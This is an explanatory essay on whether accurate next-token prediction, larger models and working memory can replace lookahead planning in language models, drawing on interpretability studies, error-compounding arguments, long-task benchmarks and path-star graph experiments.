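# Planning and Prediction in Language Models: Can Better Prediction, Scale and Working Memory Replace Lookahead?

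## Predicting correctly, considering alternatives and planning

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write by running a language model repeatedly, adding one word or part of a word each time. People often know roughly where a sentence, proof or program is heading before they start it. Since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether a language model has to do anything similar. Some think coherent writing and sound reasoning require lookahead, which means doing some computation about later steps before choosing the current one. Others think lookahead only compensates for weak prediction, so a model that predicts each next word accurately enough doesn't need it.

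Many positions lie in between. Larger models might need less lookahead than small ones. A network might learn from a search program's results to give the answers without searching. It might also prepare for later words in its internal computation, or do without lookahead by using working memory, a store for intermediate results. Testing these possibilities requires a clear definition of "planning", because the word can mean anything from getting the answer right to comparing possible futures.

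### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, the network runs once from input to output over the text so far (the context). This run is called a forward pass. The text goes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at each token position. The final layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A small program outside the network then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities (sampling), and adds it to the context. Then the next forward pass begins. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that, unless an experimenter intervenes inside the model, a reply depends on the context, the weights (the numbers that training fixed inside the network)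 and the random draws. Two runs of the same model on the same question can therefore end differently.

A model can also write out its reasoning before answering, which is called chain of thought. Each token of that reasoning is added to the context for later forward passes, so intermediate results stay available. Lookahead in written reasoning, or in a search program outside the network, is explicit, and anyone can read it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) contrasts written reasoning with latent planning, which takes place entirely in hidden states.

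"One token at a time" describes the output. It leaves open what the network computes on the way there, and a little probability shows why. Take the opening "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose that of 100 texts with this opening, 70 go on "an accountant", 20 "a bookkeeper" and 10 "a clerk". A perfect predictor then gives "an" a probability of 0.7. That number belongs to the article, but it reflects the noun, which comes later. In general, the exact probability of the next token is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it:

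$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\sum_{c}P(x_{t+1},c\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $c$ runs over everything that could come after $x_{t+1}$. So accurate next-token probabilities already take the future into account. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) makes a related point, citing a proof that next-token prediction is equivalent in theory to modelling whole sequences at once. The paper's conclusion is that token-by-token output does not make the computation behind it short-sighted.

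The equation determines the right numbers, but not how a network computes them. A network might compute "accountant" first and derive the article from it. Or it might have learned that similar openings tend to be followed by "an", and have nothing about accountants in its hidden states when it outputs the article.

### What is left for planning to do

If a system gets the output right the first time, planning would make no visible difference in that case. It can make a difference in other cases, and the psychology of decision-making gives a fairly clear account of which ones. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek et al., 2026) defines planning as simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. It contrasts planning with model-free choice, which relies on how actions turned out in the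 same or similar situations in the past. Model-free choice is fast but needs that past experience. Planning can find good actions in situations the planner has never met, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With $K$ options at each of $N$ steps there are $K^N$ sequences to consider, so ten steps with three options each make 59,049. A substitute that avoids this search would therefore be attractive, but the obvious place for it to fail is in situations where it lacks relevant experience.

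Predicting correctly, considering alternatives and planning are three properties with different tests, but claims that prediction can replace planning tend to conflate them. This is a working distinction, assembled from research on language models and animal learning.

A system predicts correctly if it produces the right output, by whatever process. Testing this requires only an answer key, so a pass reveals nothing about the process. For example, given a first line that ends in "grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's small Gemma-2-2B both produce a second line that rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found candidate rhyme words active in Claude's hidden states before the second line had begun, as Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Nainani and colleagues looked for the same thing in Gemma and did not find it.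 Gemma's internal features that favour the rhyme word had an effect only at the very end of the line, which the paper calls improvisation.

A system considers alternatives if it represents more than one possible continuation before committing to one. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, in *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, list this as one component of planning, alongside computation over long horizons and the selective reuse of past information. Testing for it requires examining the system's process, either in written reasoning or in hidden states. Researchers commonly examine hidden states with a probe, a small model trained to extract a particular piece of information from them.

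The spread of a model's output probabilities is not enough to show that it is considering alternatives. A model that gives "an" a probability of 0.7 and "a" 0.3 is uncertain about the article, but may not represent either of the nouns that could follow, such as "accountant" or "bookkeeper". A successful probe is not enough either, because the network may not use the information the probe detects. To show that it does, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the hidden state and observe whether the output changes. The couplet experiment on Claude included one. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. The line normally ended in "rabbit", but it ended in "habit" when the experimenters suppressed "rabbit".

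A system plans if it chooses its present step because of the evaluated future consequences of that step and its rivals. The test is to change the consequences, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the choice changes. Psychologists developed a test of this form for animals, under the name outcome devaluation. As *Investigating habits* describes it, the psychologist Adams trained animals on a simple task, such as pressing a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, and returned the animals to the task with no reward on offer. Animals without extensive training now performed the action less, so their behaviour had depended on what the action would bring. (Withholding the reward matters, because an animal that received the spoiled food again could learn to stop from that experience alone.)

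*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a milder version, in which mice fed for 45 minutes before the test on either the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour. Habitual pressing would not fall in this way, because the situation triggers the action regardless of the outcome's current value. *Motivational control of habits* describes habitual control as retrieving cached action values from memory, without constructing or searching a mental model. A language model recalling a learned answer would be doing something similar.

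The devaluation test can mislead in both directions. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed behaviour looks like habit when an experimenter doesn't lower the outcome's value enough. A new goal buried in a long prompt could likewise make a language model's goal-directed behaviour look like habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues report arguments for both kinds of error in another standard laboratory task. Choices that look model-free may come from planning on wrong assumptions about the task, and apparent planning may come from a sophisticated form of model-free learning.

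That second error is especially likely with language models because they have learned from so much text. Schulz and Scheuber note that a model can give the expected answers to an anxiety questionnaire by extrapolating from descriptions of anxious people, without any process that resembles anxiety. A model could likewise produce a plan by extrapolating from plans in its training text, without any process that resembles planning. Changing the goal therefore gives better evidence of planning when the training text is unlikely to have covered the new goal, and the evidence is stronger still when an intervention inside the network supports it.

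### The sum that should come to 106

A small arithmetic puzzle shows how predicting correctly, considering alternatives and planning can occur separately. The equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 is correct, and the task is to change exactly one integer on the left so that the total becomes 106. The answer is to change the 4 to a 6, since 42 + 64 = 106.

A system could predict the 6 correctly by recall, without considering any alternatives. If the puzzle and its solution appeared in the training text, the network may simply produce the 6, as it would the next line of a well-known song.

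Another system might first list three possible edits: changing the 7 to a 9, the 4 to a 6, or an 8 to a 10. If it then changes the 4 because that edit looks most like edits in similar puzzles, it has considered alternatives without working out what any of them would lead to.

A third system computes the totals. Changing the 7 to a 9 gives 36 + 64 = 100, which is too low. Changing an 8 to a 10 gives 28 + 80 = 108, which is too high. The system chooses to change the 4 to a 6 because that gives 106, so it is planning, though on a very small scale.

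All three systems print the same equation, so checking it against the answer key cannot distinguish them. Changing the target from 106 to 96 can. The correct edit is then to change the 7 to an 8, since 32 + 64 = 96. The recalled answer is now wrong, and so is the choice by resemblance if the 4 still looks like the natural number to change. The system that computes totals finds the correct edit by the same procedure as before, though it has to extend its list of candidates to include changes to the 7.

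Even here a pass is not conclusive, because a system with a stored table of targets and edits would also move to the 7, without computing any totals. Such a table is an extreme case of amortisation, which means doing computation during training so that the network can later give the answer without repeating it. Unusual numbers make a ready-made table less plausible, but a network that has learned a general rule for such puzzles would be harder to detect.

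A quicker method than trying candidates is to compare how much each number affects the total, which has to rise by 14. Adding 1 to the 4 raises the total by 7, adding 1 to the 7 raises it by 4, and adding 1 to an 8 raises it by 8. Only 7 divides 14. Someone who notices this has compared the consequences of all the possible edits in a single step, and the same comparison works for any target. So planning doesn't have to involve trying one option after another.

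### What GPT-4's failures showed

The puzzle comes from Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher. He and his colleagues tested a pre-release version of GPT-4 and published the results in 2023. GPT-4 got the puzzle wrong. Newport reports in *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*, a 2024 *New Yorker* article, how Bubeck explained the human solution in a talk at MIT. Bubeck saw the 7, noticed that 14 is 7 times 2, and concluded that the 4 had to become a 6. He called this "some kind of planning".

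Bubeck and colleagues found that GPT-4 also failed a Towers of Hanoi puzzle (moving disks between rods without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one) that had a five-move solution. Nor could it write a sensible poem whose last line reversed the words of its first. Its poem began "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I." They attributed such failures to a "local and greedy process" of generating the next word, and argued that next-word prediction lacked planning and working memory.

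The poem seems to me*

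## How accuracy at each step changes the need to plan

Some of the work that looks like planning could disappear as a language model's predictions improve. If each step is more likely to be right, the model may have less to undo and less reason to check, and its users may throw away fewer drafts. Similarly, a programmer who makes one mistake in every ten thousand lines spends much less time testing, tracing faults and rewriting than one who makes a mistake in every ten.

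This first-time-right argument has four premises:

- Lookahead, checking and backtracking mostly serve to prevent or repair errors.
- Accuracy per step can rise high enough for the length of the task.
- Accuracy holds up during the task, so the thousandth step is about as reliable as the first.
- The model can get a step right without working out later steps.

Whether better prediction can replace lookahead depends mostly on whether a model can get steps right without working out later ones. If a network finds the right step by computing what comes after it, better prediction has only moved lookahead inside the network. Some steps are right or wrong only because of what follows. For example, a line of code can run perfectly and still commit the program to a file format that makes a later feature impossible.

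### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a model makes an error with probability $e$ at each step, independently of the other steps, and any error spoils the result. A sequence of $L$ steps is then flawless with probability $(1-e)^L$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and solving for the length gives

$$L=\frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

The table applies the formula to three levels of accuracy. Its last column assumes that someone can recognise a flawless draft of 1,000 steps and starts again from the beginning after every failure.

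| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 90% probability | Average drafts needed for 1,000 flawless steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | about 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 2.7 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 1.1 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the achievable length about ten times greater. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.99% also reduces the redrafting needed for a 1,000-step task from an impractical amount to almost none. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. On a test of single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score, which few people would notice.

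### LeCun's objection and the replies to it

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that researchers should stop building autoregressive models, which generate each token from the ones before it. He defined $e$ as the probability that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers, so an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. In his view, training can make $e$ smaller but can't eliminate the problem. A Japanese web note, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), reproduces his wording. LeCun was still making the case in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

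LeCun and the optimists can agree on the algebra, but they disagree about whether real models make errors at a fixed rate and whether those errors are independent and irreversible. LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, recounted in Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replaces the single error rate with two. A few key tokens carry most of the risk, while grammar and the accumulated context constrain the rest so tightly that their error rate approaches zero. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, and treating errors as independent within each group, the probability of a flawless text becomes

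$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 key tokens each have a 1% chance of error and the rest a 0.001% chance. The whole text will be free of errors about 81% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, that would happen about once in 23,000 attempts. But if longer texts keep adding key tokens at the same rate, the chance of an error-free text still falls toward zero as length grows, only more slowly. I also expect lookahead to matter most at key tokens, because grammar and context don't determine them.

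Another reply is that many different outputs are acceptable. A commenter in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that, for almost any set of variables, the joint probability falls as their number grows. A low probability for one exact text therefore doesn't mean that the model is unlikely to write a coherent and true one. LeCun's tree does allow for more than one correct answer, so this reply works by lowering $e$, because a synonym or a differently organised proof no longer counts as an error. If some fraction of tokens still leaves the tree for good, the probability of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length.

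The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) develops a formal version of the compounding argument and assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable if the output has to match a reference token by token, but it fits badly with written reasoning, where a model can correct a wrong sum. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accordingly treats it as an empirical question whether a formula with recoverable errors fits the results of verifier-guided systems better than $(1-e)^L$.

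Even imperfect error recovery would let a model complete much longer tasks. If a model makes errors at 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them before they do damage, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the task length it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Self-correction counters LeCun's claim that language models are doomed, but it doesn't support the claim that accurate prediction makes checking unnecessary, because noticing and repairing errors is a form of checking.

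### What the chain rule leaves unproved

Defenders of next-token prediction have a more general argument, based on the chain rule of probability. Any probability distribution over sequences breaks down exactly into a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(r_1,r_2,\dots,r_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(r_i\mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

For any way of writing, including one that involves careful planning, some possible next-token predictor would produce the same texts with the same frequencies. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction.

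Such a predictor exists, but its predictions could still take a lot of computation. For example, after the text "The smaller prime factor of 8,051 is", an ideal predictor gives all its probability to 83, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. The chain rule guarantees that this prediction exists, but a model that makes it must either factor the number or have the answer stored.

The chain rule doesn't show that training will find the predictor, either. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) connects this problem with imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert. A self-driving car trained this way can drift slightly, reach a position the expert was never in, and drift further. The paper cites a proof that ordinary next-token training can avoid this amplification of errors entirely if the family of models being trained can represent the true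 distribution. If it can't, avoiding amplification is still possible in principle, but there is a limit to how much any efficient training algorithm can reduce it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also find LeCun's objection incomplete. Compounding errors can keep a model from executing a plan, but the model may still have learned a good one, and a program that verifies each step and backtracks after mistakes might recover it. They worry more that training may never produce an accurate next-token predictor on tasks whose first step depends on the last.

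### Executing a plan that someone else has made

Sinha and colleagues separated execution from planning by giving models the plan. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the experimenters gave the model a word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Because each word determined the next step and the dictionary stayed in the context, the task required no planning or outside knowledge.

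The main experiment tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. The models answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

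Larger models kept going for more turns, and the gains did not appear to shrink across the sizes tested. The task needs so little knowledge that a larger store of facts can't easily explain the gains. Sinha and colleagues suggest that large networks may contain redundant circuits that average out errors. They tried to imitate this redundancy by taking majority votes among many answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, but voting helped only marginally.

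Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the premise that it doesn't fall during a task. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn against the total the model had just reported, so an earlier mistake didn't count again. The decline might have come from the longer context or from the models' own earlier mistakes. To distinguish between these causes, they replaced a model's previous answers with artificial ones, controlling the share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

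Even when the record contained no errors, the models in the main experiment became less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding wrong answers to the record lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which rewards a model for predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them.

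Earlier mistakes may also lead to later ones outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three tests of AI agents, which are models that act repeatedly using tools. They judged that the agents' earlier mistakes had contributed to later ones in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). I would treat these percentages as rough because they come from the researchers' own reading of the records, without a controlled comparison.

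Written reasoning removed the effect in the controlled task. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers instead of likely continuations, or because they worked out each turn afresh. Telling models to recheck their previous totals worked less well. Gemma models improved at first and then ran out of context, while Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

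The experimenters also asked models to add up many words in a single turn. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested could reliably handle more than six. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per addition. But GPT-5 wrote out intermediate results and had chances to correct them, so this figure isn't the accuracy of its individual next-token predictions.

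Failure on a long task doesn't necessarily mean that a model planned badly, since models in these experiments failed even when they were given the plan. The results also support part of the first-time-right argument, because greater reliability let models finish longer tasks. But they can't show that reliability replaces planning, because the experimenters did the planning.

### A million steps without an error

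*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved a much longer version of the Towers of Hanoi, the disk-moving puzzle that GPT-4 had failed when it took only five moves. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves, and the system made all of them correctly. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers.

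The system used a separate model call for each move. Each call received the position of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy for the puzzle, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The input included none of the reasoning from earlier calls, so the model had no long record of mistakes to imitate.

Splitting the task up would not have been enough. Meyerson and colleagues found error rates of around 1 in 1,000 for responses of ordinary length. At that rate, the chance of a million flawless moves is about 1 in $10^{456}$. The system therefore sampled several answers for every move and accepted one only when it was $k$ votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is correct with probability $p$, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the correct move with probability

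$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p=0.999$, a lead of two votes gives an error rate of about one in a million per move, and the whole solution succeeds about 35% of the time. A lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, lowers the error rate to about one in a billion and raises overall success to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

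Small steps also made voting practical. If each call had to produce a long run of moves, two calls would rarely produce exactly the same one, so the system would need many more samples before one answer pulled ahead. In their analysis, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Voting works only if the samples don't share mistakes. In two trial runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. To reduce shared mistakes, the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the reasoning had become confused and circular.

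Voting helped Meyerson and colleagues a lot but Sinha and colleagues only a little, perhaps because the models voted under different conditions. Meyerson and colleagues gave each call a short, clean context and a very easy decision. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, every vote on a given turn used the same long record, including any errors in it, so the votes were more likely to be wrong together. No experiment has compared the two set-ups directly.

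The million-step system used voting to correct errors in individual samples, although its result is sometimes credited to accuracy per step. It drew at least three samples for every move, more than three million in all, and compared them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes the voting as redundancy, like the extra bits that protect a message on a noisy line. The system could do without lookahead because the strategy in the prompt already determined the right move from the current position. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and left "insight", the discovery of a strategy, for later work. They report promising early results from a version that breaks up multiplication problems by itself.

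### How a model's own text changes its plan

A model's earlier output isn't always harmful. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* proposes that a model is least certain how to continue at the beginning, when the context is text written by someone else, so its first outputs rely on general expectations from training. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more like what it would write, and its plan for the rest shifts and then settles.

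The paper tests this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In one experiment, each model wrote 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults for each of 69 starting heights. The experiment then measured how well hidden states at earlier positions predicted later guesses. Predictions got much worse with distance, which suggests that the models prepared only a short way ahead. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew. By late in the list, hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's upcoming numbers and almost all of it in Qwen's.

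I think this is weaker evidence of planning than the paper claims. The models always chose the most probable token, which often produces repetitive lists that are easy to predict. The researchers didn't change the hidden states to see whether the later numbers changed, so the result shows only that the hidden states contained information about those numbers.

The other experiment had a known right answer, because the models had to continue a series of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve. They then continued a series of 64 numbers they had generated themselves. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. Over the following numbers, both models moved back towards the true average. But with self-generated context, Llama's first numbers were significantly closer to the true average in only three of the seven conditions, and significantly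 further away in two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant.

Together with the running totals, these results suggest that a model's own text tends to keep it on its current course. That would help when the course is sound and hurt when it contains errors. Because the error rate changes during the task, a single value of $e$ measured on the first step can be too high or too low for later steps.

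### Why longer time horizons do not isolate prediction

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR defines an AI agent's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If errors are independent, doubling the achievable length means halving the error rate, so the trend could be read as a measure of better prediction.

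Some evidence supports this reading. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents can often write code in one go where a person would work through several versions.

But the agents also work over many steps, with tools, within a limit on tokens and time. METR's typical example of a several-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to agents being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, together with improved reasoning and tool use. An agent that adapts well to its mistakes can finish a long task without getting everything right the first time.

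In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed how much the extra work matters by giving the same model different token allowances. One recent model's horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its allowance rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. The larger allowance gave the model more room to reason, explore and fix mistakes, but didn't make it better at predicting the next token in any given context. AISI found that extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its work, for instance by running code. On a health benchmark that offers little such feedback, every model's performance levelled off within its usual allowance.

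Time horizons don't convert neatly into error rates either. An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, which wouldn't happen if it depended only on length and a constant error rate. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

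METR also chooses a suitable surrounding program for each model before testing it, so two agents could reach the same time horizon with quite different mixtures of accurate prediction, written reasoning and repeated checking.

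## Why training on the next token can fail to teach lookahead

The argument that accurate prediction can replace lookahead assumes that training can produce an accurate predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small puzzle on which training fails to do this. Their models fitted the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new examples of the same kind. Only one step of the puzzle needs lookahead, and the usual way of training language models removes most of the information a network could use to learn that step.

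### Teacher forcing and the path-star puzzle

When a language model generates text, it continues from what it has already written, including any mistakes. During training, it usually receives a finished text and, at every position, predicts the next token from the correct earlier ones. If it gets the third word wrong, training adjusts the weights, but the model still receives the correct third word when it predicts the fourth. This method, called teacher forcing, is efficient because one forward pass gives a prediction at every position. But the correct earlier tokens can make later ones easy to predict without looking ahead.

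Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle uses a path-star graph, a set of numbered points (nodes) joined by one-way links (edges). Several arms of equal length lead away from a central start node and never meet. Here is one with five arms:

- 7 → 12 → 40 → 3 → 88
- 7 → 55 → 19 → 62 → 31
- 7 → 26 → 90 → 14 → 5
- 7 → 71 → 8 → 47 → 33
- 7 → 64 → 2 → 59 → 76

The model receives the 20 edges in random order, together with the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal. If the goal is 31, the answer is 7, 55, 19, 62, 31. A person would probably work backwards, following the edges from 31 to 62, then to 19 and 55. Only the choice of 55 requires this work, because every node between the start and the goal has a single outgoing edge.

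Under teacher forcing, the network already has 55 in its input when it predicts 19. It can find the edge that begins with 55 and copy the node at the other end, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's facial cues.

They argue that the network learns to copy early in training because copying is a simple rule. It then predicts 19, 62 and 31 almost perfectly, so those tokens cause hardly any further change to the weights, even though they could have taught it how the nodes of an arm connect. That leaves the first node, 55, which gives an all-or-nothing signal. Getting from 31 to 55 takes three backward lookups in a row, and an error in any of them leads to an arbitrary node, so a procedure with two correct lookups scores no better than one with none. If the network could perform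 ten different operations at each step, it would have 1,000 combinations to search, and $10^{18}$ for an arm of 19 nodes.

Average accuracy can hide this failure. Suppose a network picks one of the five arms at random and then follows the edges perfectly. With the correct earlier tokens supplied, it gets the first node right 20% of the time and the other three always, an average of 80%. More generally, for $D$ arms with $n$ nodes each after the start, the average is

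$$\frac{1/D+(n-1)}{n}$$

With five arms of 19 nodes, that comes to about 96%. But when the network writes the path by itself, it gets the whole path right one time in five, however long the arms are, and making it better at following edges wouldn't raise that rate.

### The experiments and two repairs

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two Transformers, the standard architecture for language models: GPT-Mini, which they trained from scratch, and GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text. They also tested Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running state. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on graphs of the same shape with differently numbered nodes. The table gives the percentage of five-node paths, counting the start, that each model got entirely right.

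| Arms | Model | Standard training | Answer reversed | Earlier answer tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT-Mini | 49.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 2 | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | Mamba | 48.5 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| 5 | GPT-Mini | 19.1 | 100 | 0.0 |
| 5 | GPT-2 Large | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 5 | Mamba | 20.2 | 99.1 | 0.0 |

After standard training, every model chose the correct arm only about as often as it would by guessing. To confirm that the models were copying, the experimenters supplied a randomly chosen first node, usually on a wrong arm. On the five-arm graphs, the models followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time. Compounding errors didn't cause the failure, since GPT-Mini's accuracy barely fell after the correct first node, even on paths of 40 nodes.

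The experimenters also trained GPT-2 Large on the first node alone, with nothing to copy, to test whether the copying rule damaged learning more directly, for example by steering the network towards a bad solution. With five arms, the model got the first node right 18.9% of the time. The first node is therefore hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut does harm because it stops the other tokens from helping the network learn it.

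Reversing the answer avoids the problem by removing the need for lookahead. The model writes 31, 62, 19, 55, 7, and each token requires only one lookup. But somebody has to know the easier order in advance, and a novel or a large program may not have one.

Teacherless training, as Bachmann and Nagarajan call it, keeps the answer in its original order but replaces the earlier answer tokens with placeholders, so the network has to work out every node from the graph. GPT-2 Large could do this on some graphs, and during training it became accurate on the later nodes first, as it would if it were working back from the goal. The lookahead happens inside the network, which must have the whole path available before it outputs the first node. But the method was unreliable. GPT-2 Large scored zero when the path had 20 nodes or the graph had 20 arms, and in most of the failures the models couldn't even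 fit the training examples.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that the same thing happens with stories. A plot twist depends on a backstory that the author planned. A network can easily predict the resolution once it has read the backstory, so it may never learn to plan a backstory itself. Their other experiment was on three-digit addition. Hiding the answer during training let a model learn from fewer examples than standard training did, and reversing the digits worked slightly better still. They had no results for very large models.

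### Which changes make the puzzle learnable

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure and found that part of the difficulty lies in how the puzzle presents the graph. When the edges of each arm stayed together in order, and the question came before the graph, a standard model learned the task in all 11 training runs for every number of arms from two to five. When the edges were shuffled individually, it failed in every run. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the first node in an ordered arm is always a fixed distance before the goal, so the model can find it by counting back.

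Frydenlund also proved that a standard language model can represent a solution to the shuffled puzzle, so the obstacle is learning it. An "encoder-only" Transformer, in which every position can use information from every other position, did learn it fairly consistently, whereas a standard language model uses only earlier positions. The encoder-only model needed extra layers and training examples that repeated the same graph with different goals.

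The more serious challenge to Bachmann and Nagarajan came a year later, when Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got standard models to learn small shuffled graphs under teacher forcing. Several separate changes worked:

- hiding some of the earlier answer tokens, or replacing them with random nodes
- choosing the goal from anywhere along an arm, so that it is sometimes only a step or two from the start
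- mixing graphs of different sizes
- training on arms that branch like trees, and then testing on ordinary arms

According to Frydenlund, these changes all create easier versions of the same problem. A network that learns to trace back one edge can build on that to trace back two. Some of the changes leave the copying shortcut fully available, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation for the failure. Training on the original puzzle fails because the puzzle offers the shortcut and lacks easier cases to learn from. Ordinary text contains problems of many sizes, so training on it is less likely to fail this completely.

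But the repairs are fragile. All became less effective as Frydenlund added or lengthened arms, and none of the graphs had more than five arms. Hu and colleagues had also tried using intermediate nodes as goals, without success. When Frydenlund repeated that repair under conditions closer to the original experiment, with a fixed set of training graphs, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

In one of Frydenlund's experiments, models had to list the first and last node of each arm, in sorted order, before giving the answer. They learned which arm to begin with but usually couldn't find its other end, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is rebuilding an arm from shuffled edges, not planning. But if planning means choosing a step by its consequences, rebuilding the arms is part of it, because that is how the network works out where each arm leads. The result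 still shows that a model can fail the puzzle even when it has no choice to make.

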